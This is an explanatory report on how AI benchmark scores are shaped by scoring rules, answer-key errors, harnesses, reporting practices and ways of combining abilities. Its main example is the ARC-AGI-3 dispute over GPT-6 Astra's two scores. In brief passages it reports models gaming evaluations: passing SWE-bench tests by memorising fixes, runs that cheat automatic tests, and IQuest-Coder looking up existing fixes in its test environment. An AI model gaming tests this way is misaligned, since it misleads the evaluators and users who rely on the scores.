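ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. It revised or left out games that didn't meet this standard, so the figure partly reflects how the games were selected rather than how well people perform. An average tester would score far less than 100% on the scale used for AI. Five of the public games had exactly ten plays each, and ARC Prize lists how far each player got. Because a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, the average for those 50 plays could be at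 most 67%, however efficient the players were (calculated for this reference). With help from Claude, momom2 estimated an average human score of 40 to 80% from the paper's graphs. The upper end of that range looks too high for these five games, and ARC Prize describes the private games as harder.

The choice between a panel and an average tester matters as much on ARC-AGI-2. When that benchmark launched, ARC Prize (2025) listed a human score of 100% for a panel, because at least two people had solved each task, and 60% for the average tester. A model that scores 80% would beat the average tester but not the panel. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Chollet and colleagues report that the 407 people they tested solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids in tasks that the makers later rejected. For the final benchmark, the figure is 66% across all attempts but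 75% when the results are aggregated by task.

A panel can make a difficult task look easy. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a task, there is an 80% chance that at least two out of nine will solve it (calculated for this report). A larger panel raises that chance. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online tried each ARC-AGI-1 task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. According to the study, more people or more attempts would probably have raised this figure.

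A human panel's success is good evidence that a task is within human ability, which is what ARC Prize and *H-ARC* set out to show. But a panel is a misleading standard for a single machine, because machines also do much better as a group. The winner of the 2020 ARC competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that the teams together solved 49%. A fair comparison would set one machine against one person, or a group of machines against a group of people.

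### All-or-nothing marking and apparent jumps

ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit for an unfinished game, but many benchmarks give credit only when everything is right. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing each level it reaches and always matches the human pace. It would finish a whole five-level game 59% of the time, so it would average 59% if only finished games counted. The same system would average 74% if the score were the share of levels completed, and 69% with ARC Prize's weights (arithmetic for this reference).

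All-or-nothing marking can also make steady progress look sudden. If a task has ten steps and a system gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The rise from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49 points and looks like a breakthrough, even though the larger rise from 0.5 to 0.8 looks like a small improvement from almost nothing.

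*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argues that a scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. On arithmetic problems, the performance of GPT-3 family models seemed to jump with size when only an exactly correct answer counted. Performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many symbols of the answer were wrong. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss.

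The AI researcher Jason Wei replied that people often want an exactly correct answer. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a jump in exact answers can be a real jump in usefulness even if the underlying skill grew steadily. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models stayed at chance level until their error in predicting text during training fell below a certain point, even under continuous scoring rules. Schaeffer and his co-authors therefore convincingly explain many apparent jumps, but not all of them. The calculation above also assumes that mistakes are independent and final, but a system that corrects its own mistakes can do better than *p*¹⁰.

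Percentages calculated under different scoring rules may not be comparable. The Decoder warns that scores from the first two ARC-AGI tests can't be compared with those from ARC-AGI-3, because the older tests only check whether a model solves a task. A model that scores 80% on the old puzzles and 25% on the new games may still have completed every level of the games, but with twice as many actions as a person.

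### Wrong answer keys

Every scoring rule depends on a correct answer key. If a share *f* of the answers in the key is wrong, a system that solves every problem scores 1 − *f*. A system that solves a share *p* scores about *p*(1 − *f*), if the faulty items are as hard as the rest and the system never gives the key's wrong answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, systems that should score 90% and 60% score 81% and 54%. Their order stays the same, but the better system appears to have more left to learn than it does. When the best systems have already mastered a benchmark, such errors can make it look unsolved.

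ARC-AGI-2 allows two guesses at each task. According to ARC Prize, this accounts for deliberate ambiguity in some tasks and guards against mistakes in the dataset. But the second guess also raises the scores of unreliable systems. If each guess has an independent 50% chance of being right, allowing two raises the expected score from 50% to 75%.

Even carefully made benchmarks can contain many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. Not every error makes the listed answer wrong, so the old scores were not necessarily 42% too low, but old and new scores are not directly comparable. Removing seven problems that a model had failed to solve from a set of 50 would alone raise its score from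 40% to 46.5% (calculated for this report).

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems and uses automatic tests to check whether a model has fixed the code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. By our calculation, that is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed.

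The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original programmer's fix can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct fixes, so the test can reward memory over skill. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed". Automatic tests can also accept a solution that cheats, and METR has to decide how to count such runs when it estimates time horizons.

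## Why can one model score 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were based on the same set of semi-private games and the same scoring rule, but the harness and the reasoning effort were different. The harness is the software around the model, and it affects the run that is scored. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation the model spends before it answers.

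### What each harness keeps

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the earlier material is sent again. In a game that takes hundreds of moves, the harness determines which earlier material the model receives.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every provider and carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's provider designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets long.

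| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses' scores ranges from 35.9 points at max effort to 80.5 points at low effort (calculated for this report).

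The 99.9% run also cost 28% less than the 62.7% run. More reasoning generally made runs cheaper too, which ARC Prize attributes to models solving games in fewer moves and so making fewer requests. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. This comparison leaves out the combinations that Astra solved with only one harness.

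With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter, 34 points more than its best Standard score. TNW concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning setting. That is true of these runs, but scores so close to 100% leave little room for extra reasoning to improve them. If "none" switches off private reasoning, the Adapter had no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting must have come from how the Adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

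In the Standard column, Astra unexpectedly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. Chance may also have played a part, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. One game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, so the differences within the Adapter column equal less than two games, while the gap between "low" and "none" in the Standard column equals almost ten (calculated for this report).

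The budget is also a test condition. The same policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, it would have cut the runs short, and the Standard runs would probably have lost more because they were more expensive.

### Who built and ran the harnesses?

TNW says that ARC Prize's "own harness returned 62.7%, OpenAI's returned 99.9%". The software developer Simon Willison also calls the Adapter OpenAI's custom harness. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) calls it an "OpenAI-specific context-management adapter". A reader could easily conclude from these descriptions that OpenAI tested its own model and reported the higher score.

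ARC Prize gives a different account. The Foundation ran Astra with both harnesses, and according to its testing policy, it runs ARC-AGI-3 evaluations from its own open-source repository. OpenAI designed the memory features that the Adapter uses. ARC Prize's account deserves more weight because the Foundation did the testing. The confusion is understandable because OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the 99.9% to "our responses API harness".

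### A mismatched comparison

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Sol and Opus scores came from ARC Prize's official harness without the providers' memory features. In a footnote, OpenAI identified Astra's harness and said that it changed two settings to match real-world performance better, but did not say that the other models had run without those changes. The comparison with Sol spread widely, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated it without mentioning the harness.

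The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, with both models at maximum effort. This reduces Astra's lead from 92.1 points to 54.9 (calculated for this report), which is still a very large improvement.

The comparison with Opus 5 should also be made at the same effort setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the Foundation only had time to test that model on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort with the Standard harness, so its lead at that setting was 24.6 points (calculated for this report). This comparison is still approximate, because the two companies may mean different amounts of computation by "high".

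### The dispute of July 2026

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, almost four times Sol's 7.8%. Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the harness caused much of Sol's poor result.

OpenAI found two problems with the harness. First, it discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A single game screen has 64 × 64 cells, so at one character per cell Sol could see at most about 42 screens (calculated for this report).

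When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also produced about a sixth as much output with the settings on, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

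The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score was for the public games and Opus 5's was for the semi-private ones. Sol's two official scores, 13.3% and 7.8%, show that the choice of games matters. It isn't clear which set is harder in general. ARC Prize's testing policy says the public games are harder, but the Foundation has elsewhere said the private games are.

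The published figures aren't enough to determine which model was ahead. If OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, Sol would get 22.5% and remain behind Opus 5. If they added 25 points, as they did to its public score, Sol would get 32.8% and take the lead (both calculated for this report). Opus 5 might also have scored higher with better memory.

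ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But The Decoder notes that ARC Prize may have used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the same harness would have disadvantaged OpenAI's model more than Anthropic's.

### Harnesses from outside the laboratories

Larger changes to the software produced larger jumps in score. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up code for graphics processors. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. With AVO, Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%.

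NVIDIA warns against crediting AVO with the 70-point gain over Opus 5's official 30%, because the reasoning setting and the whole evaluation setup were different. The games were different too. NVIDIA also compares AVO with VISTA, another harness that completed every public level with Opus 5. AVO took 6,624 actions and VISTA took 7,542, but the two harnesses differ in memory and in how they show the game to the model, among other things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part.

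*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result from Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. The harness saved each game's history in a file and let Opus 5 search that file and run its own programs. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. ARC Prize turns such tools off by default. They can be a big advantage when the score counts only moves in the game, because a model can test its ideas in a script without using any moves.

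These results are for games that anyone can study in advance. The Decoder reports that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on an environment that the harness's makers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two environments are a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a perfect score on public games will carry over to new ones.

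| Model and harness | Score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official | 7.8% | Semi-private |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official | 13.3% | Public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% | Public |
| Claude Opus 5, official | 30.2% | Semi-private |
| Claude Opus 5, AVO | 100% | Public |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 62.7% | Semi-private |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | Semi-private |

### Does Chollet's line settle these cases?

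According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to the July dispute by ruling out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of the provider's interface can turn on.

OpenAI's two settings pass this test because OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so it could have given the same justification before running the benchmark. They pass even though OpenAI selected them after seeing a disappointing score, which is normally a reason for suspicion. The hand-made harness in the Duke test clearly fails.

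AVO and the Strands toolkit are harder to classify. Both are general-purpose systems, but their developers added software to connect them to the games. NVIDIA took several elements of AVO's connection from VISTA, which was already playing ARC-AGI-3. The Strands code includes instructions for how the model should write its moves, including the notation for clicking on a cell. Chollet's ban on knowledge of the format would exclude Strands if taken literally.

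A rule against any built-in knowledge of the test would also exclude ARC Prize's own software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* describes a program that recognises the names of the available actions and expects coordinates from 0 to 63. Every harness needs this much knowledge to pass on a move. A more workable rule would ban only knowledge that helps a system choose its moves. Even then, someone would have to judge whether a suggestion such as "keep a log and search it" is general advice or a strategy for these games. Testing a frozen harness on games its developers have never seen would provide better evidence than inspecting its code.

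Chollet's rule also leaves open whether two permitted setups are comparable. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

### A model or a system?

ARC Prize originally excluded custom harnesses because it wanted to measure a model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into the software around it. This is a good reason to use a common harness. If two models run with the same interface and prompt, their developers' skill at building agents can't explain the difference in their scores. The Standard harness also gives a model a fair chance, because the model can write down whatever it expects to need. Chollet argues that a truly general system shouldn't need special guidance when ordinary people manage without it.

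But people remember what they were thinking. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI. A person playing under July's official conditions would forget every plan after each move and have only a short note to go by. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it also puts them in a situation they had little training for. The score then depends partly on how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but not one of the four that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test (exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning).

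TNW objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. This objection would be strong if only its makers could use the harness, but it is weaker here because TNW also notes that any developer can call the features involved.

The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do in games of this kind. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, so they can't have supplied the solutions. A low score with the Standard harness is ambiguous because the model may have failed to understand a game, or may have understood it and then lost track. Sol's 7.8% did not prove that it couldn't learn such games.

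The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing Astra with other models, because the others have scores under similar conditions. It still mixes general ability with how well each model works with a minimal interface. If Adapter scores from several companies were compared, a lead could come from one company's better memory software. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result.

### Prompts, providers and test environments

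A common harness can change over time. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation rewrote its default prompt around the start of June 2026 to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The launch scores below 1% and the later, higher scores therefore come from different prompts. The new wording is unlikely to account for a rise to 30%, but nobody knows how much higher the older models would have scored with it.

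The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports on Epoch AI's review of testing conditions across the field. Even for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, popular testing libraries use different prompts and set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 1. One model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

The scaffold, another word for the harness, had a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These differences are much smaller than Astra's. A likely reason is that ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to build on what it learned many moves earlier, so losing its memory lowers its score more.

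The choice of hosting company caused the widest swings in scores. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. The causes included cut-off or empty responses, lower output limits than advertised and settings that the host passed on incorrectly. A score below 40% in such a case reflects problems with the host's service and is weak evidence of what the model knows about science. Hosts tended to serve newer models worse than established ones, so early independent tests are especially likely to understate a model's ability.

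Faults in an agent's computer environment can also change its score. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it could run only 477 of the 500 problems. A model that solved 334 of them would score 70% if the tester left out the missing problems and 66.8% if the tester counted them as failures (calculated for this report). Other faults raise scores. The coding model IQuest-Coder outscored much larger competitors on SWE-bench, but its test environment contained each project's complete history, including later changes, and the model looked up the existing fixes there.

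### Scores that changed after publication

Most readers see only the final number, and even that may change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five metrics had changed. Three of them moved back and forth or were still in question the next day.

| Metric | Model | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
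|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The other two changes were small. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, and two of Anthropic's models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a healthcare test. So the revisions did not all favour Astra, although the temporary changes to the mathematics scores made its lead look larger. A later version of OpenAI's page restored Fable 5.1's score of 87.8% and Sol's ExploitBench score of 5.5%.

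OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of available performance. Such variation could easily explain the coding score, but it is a less convincing explanation for Fable 5.1, whose score temporarily fell by 9.8 points, or about four of Tier 4's 43 problems. OpenAI was more specific about ExploitBench, saying that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy.

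Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get a higher score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious, because model versions and test settings often change in the last days before a launch. Readers can't tell from archived pages which explanation is right, because both would produce the same revised numbers.

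Picking the best of several runs raises a score even when nobody intends to mislead. OpenAI states on its page that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. In a draft sent to journalists, it gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's Adapter result at max effort. The published 99.9% is the result at high effort, the best of six results. The six average 98.3% (calculated for this report), so picking the best made little difference here. It would matter more on a test where repeated runs vary widely.

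Reuel and Hardy also found that Astra's technical document did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was larger than chance would produce. With 100 items, the standard error at 4.2% would be about 2 points, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.2 points (calculated for this report).

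## What happens when many abilities are combined into one score?

For the invented model M, the arithmetic and geometric means differed by only 1.5 points, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Real language models have much more uneven abilities than M, and for them the same choice can turn a middling score into zero. The AGI score is a good example because its makers published the domain results behind the total.

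### Ten domains, ten points each

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human abilities in three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face, are at the bottom. Broad abilities such as reasoning are in the middle, and a single general factor is at the top. Psychologists derived this arrangement using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind the correlations among scores on many tests. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and the general factor summarises that tendency.

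Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains on the broad abilities and split each domain's 10 points among narrower abilities. Auditory processing, for example, has 4 points for transcribing speech, 3 for the quality of the system's own voice, and 1 each for speech sounds, rhythm and music. A system's AGI score is the total number of points it earns.

The paper describes kinds of tasks, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try these tasks on a system and grade the results by hand. Graders can therefore switch to better tests as they appear, but two graders may give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

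| Domain (share of its 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
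| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

These 2025 results don't show what current systems can do, because OpenAI has since replaced both models, but they are still useful for comparing scoring rules. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no sensible rule would rank it lower. The size of the improvement, however, varies widely between rules.

Much of the disagreement is about the zero for long-term memory storage. In these tests, a system must, for example, recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or apply a format they discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and document search as workarounds that hide a missing memory. A harness with a searchable history, like the one from Strands Agents, might pass some of these tests, so even the zero depends partly on whether the harness counts as part of the system.

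### From the average to the weakest domain

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the compensability of the AGI score, meaning that a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. He replaces the average with a generalised mean. For domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ it is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10)^(1/*p*),

where the exponent *p* sets how much compensation the score allows. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is 10 divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/*s*. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. A system with only two domains, at 90% and 10%, would get 50% from the arithmetic mean, 30% from the geometric, 18% from the harmonic and 10% if only the weaker domain counted.

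Fourati does not want to choose one exponent, so he also averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| Fourati's results | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The 58% is an earlier total for GPT-5, one point above the current 57%. Fourati concludes that the arithmetic mean exaggerates progress and that the 24% is a better summary.

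### A zero and its floor

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because the scores are multiplied together and at least one of them is 0. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces any score below a small floor with the floor itself. He sets the floor at one millionth and describes it as a minimal detectable competence. His main formula applies it to percentages, but the result matches his 16% only if he applied it to scores written as fractions of 1, which makes the floor 0.0001%. The table, calculated for this report, shows how other floors would change the geometric mean of GPT-5's current profile.

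| Value used for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000001% | 57% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.0001% | 57% | 15% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 9% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% |

Moving the floor from 0.0001% to 1% raises the geometric mean by 23 points. The grading is far too coarse to distinguish 0.0001% from 1%, since the published results are in whole points, each worth a tenth of a domain. A real improvement in storage from 1% to 30%, the level Fourati imagines for a successor to GPT-5, would add only another 16 points. Averaging over *p* doesn't remove the problem, because the current profile still gets about 23% with a floor of 0.0001% and about 36% with a floor of 1% (calculated for this report).

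The boundaries between domains matter just as much. Reynolds (2025) writes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has one broad factor for long-term storage and retrieval. If the AGI score had followed the theory, it would have had nine domains, and GPT-5 would have scored 20% on long-term memory. GPT-5's arithmetic mean would have been 61% and its geometric mean 54%, without any floor (calculated for this report). The same answers give a geometric mean of 0% when storage has its own domain.

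Fourati instead applies geometric means inside the domains. GPT-5's reasoning score then drops from 70% to 19%, because it scored zero on adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback), and its auditory score drops from 60% to about 1%. He takes this as a sign that even his 24% is too generous. The drops are better evidence of a weakness in the method, because every finer division of abilities creates new chances of a zero. Most people would probably score zero on something if the divisions were fine enough.

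### Weights that reward the wrong profile

Giving each ability equal weight is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues do this to favour breadth, and they admit that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds objects that equal weights treat very different failures alike. A system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience, while a slow one can still learn and reason if it has time.

Reynolds therefore wants to weight each domain by how central it is to intelligence:

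weight = *λ* × human loading + (1 − *λ*) × structural importance,

with *λ* between 0.6 and 0.9. The human loading is a measure of how closely an ability goes with the general factor in people's test results. Structural importance is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on this one. Both are scaled to add up to 1 across the domains. He also lists a set of illustrative weights, from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Applied to GPT-5's current profile, they have the following effect (calculated for this report).

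| Domains | Equal weights | Reynolds's weights | Change in GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics | 30% | 38% | +7.7 |
| Reasoning, working memory | 20% | 26% | +3.6 |
| Memory retrieval, vision, hearing, speed | 40% | 29% | −4.4 |
| Memory storage | 10% | 7% | 0 |

Reynolds objected that equal weights lower the score too little for missing memory, yet his own weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63.9%. They count the domains where GPT-5 was nearly perfect more heavily, and memory storage, where it scored zero, less. This happens because he relies mainly on human loadings, which reflect how differences in storage among people correlate with differences in general ability. People with no storage at all are extremely rare, so the loadings provide very little evidence about what a mind loses without it. Reynolds acknowledges that the loadings are correlations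 and would prefer experiments that weaken one ability and measure the damage to the rest.

Giving storage more weight would not fully resolve the complaint either. If storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get 50.7%, and a system that scored zero on storage and perfectly on everything else would still get 80% (calculated for this report). A weighted average can make one ability indispensable only by giving the others no weight.

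Reynolds doesn't present his weights as final. He proposes that testers publish a band beside the equal-weight score, such as "58% (equal weights) — 52–61%", to show how the result changes as *λ* varies. This is better than a total alone, but it covers only a small part of the disagreement, because the loadings, the structural judgements and the use of an average stay fixed. His own illustrative weights put GPT-5 above the top of the band in his example. He also suggests treating a gap of more than 10 points between the two scores as a warning of an uneven profile. GPT-5's gap is 6.9 points, so it would not trigger the warning, even though its profile includes two perfect scores and a zero.

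### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Hendrycks and colleagues give good reasons to doubt their own total score. They compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its worst parts, which is hard to reconcile with using an average, where strong abilities can offset weak ones. They warn that a system with an AGI score of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the profile of abilities along with the total.

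Fourati adds evidence from psychology that limits in working memory and speed hold back reasoning. This supports the idea that some abilities depend on others, but it doesn't favour any particular formula. Human abilities are correlated, so most people's profiles are fairly even, and all the means give similar results on an even profile. Human data therefore provide little evidence about which mean suits a system that scores 100% in mathematics and 0% in memory storage.

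He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% at high effort. This is weak support, because percentages on the two tests are not directly comparable.

The arithmetic mean has the advantage of rising when any ability improves. The harmonic mean stayed at zero between GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though mathematics rose from 40% to 100% and auditory processing from 0% to 60%. Fourati considers the strictest means too harsh on uneven progress, which is one of his reasons for averaging over *p*.

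Strengths can also make up for weaknesses in practice, as when a forgetful person keeps a notebook. Reynolds distinguishes tools that extend an ability from tools that replace a missing one, and proposes to tell them apart by degrading the tools and testing again. In his invented example, two systems both score 80% on retrieval. One still scores 65% when it loses its search tool, while the other drops to 20% when it loses the long prompt that held its facts. This test is more informative than arguing over the right exponent because it measures how much a system compensates for its weaknesses. The second system may still be useful to someone who always keeps the long prompt in place.

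The choice of exponent affects only scores between the extremes. Because no domain can exceed 100%, a system gets 100% from any of the means if and only if it has 100% in every domain that the mean gives some weight. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, so their definition does not allow strength in one domain to compensate for weakness in another. The exponent still changes how close to AGI a system appears to be, and it would matter a great deal if the threshold were lower. With a threshold of 90%, a system with nine perfect domains and no memory storage would pass on the arithmetic mean but score zero on the geometric mean.

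### Do human abilities fit machines?

All of these rules start from a list of human abilities. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on how abilities correlate in people, and they may not correlate the same way in machines. GPT-5, for example, has a perfect score in mathematics and a zero in memory storage, a combination far outside the range of ordinary people. If the correlations differ, a category can still be useful, because a gap in memory matters to users either way, but it is harder to justify taking the weights from human data.

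In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also divide general intelligence into ten parts, but their list is different. Their ten "faculties" are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they note that some AI systems have abilities people lack, such as perceiving the world through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

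The same model would be assessed differently under the two lists. Mathematics is a tenth of the AGI score but is not a separate faculty in the DeepMind list. The DeepMind list includes attention and metacognition, which are not domains of the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues do not separate short-term from long-term memory, because that distinction describes mechanisms in the human brain. Their memory faculty includes knowledge of the world, where GPT-5 was strong, so GPT-5 would probably not have scored zero for memory as a whole, even though it could not store new experiences.

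### A profile with no total

Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a separate result for each of ten faculties instead of adding the results up. A system would be given the same tasks as a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. For each faculty, the tester would report the percentage of people the system outperforms, and the ten percentages would form the system's cognitive profile. Shane Legg, one of the co-authors, had earlier worked with Marcus Hutter to define intelligence as a single sum over all environments.

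A profile keeps a zero visible, and nobody has to decide how many points of mathematics are worth one point of memory. But each faculty covers many tasks, so the tester still has to combine their results into a faculty score before working out the percentage. A strong result in one kind of memory could therefore hide a weak result in another. Burnell and colleagues mention both a simple combination of the task results and a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each task, but do not settle on either.

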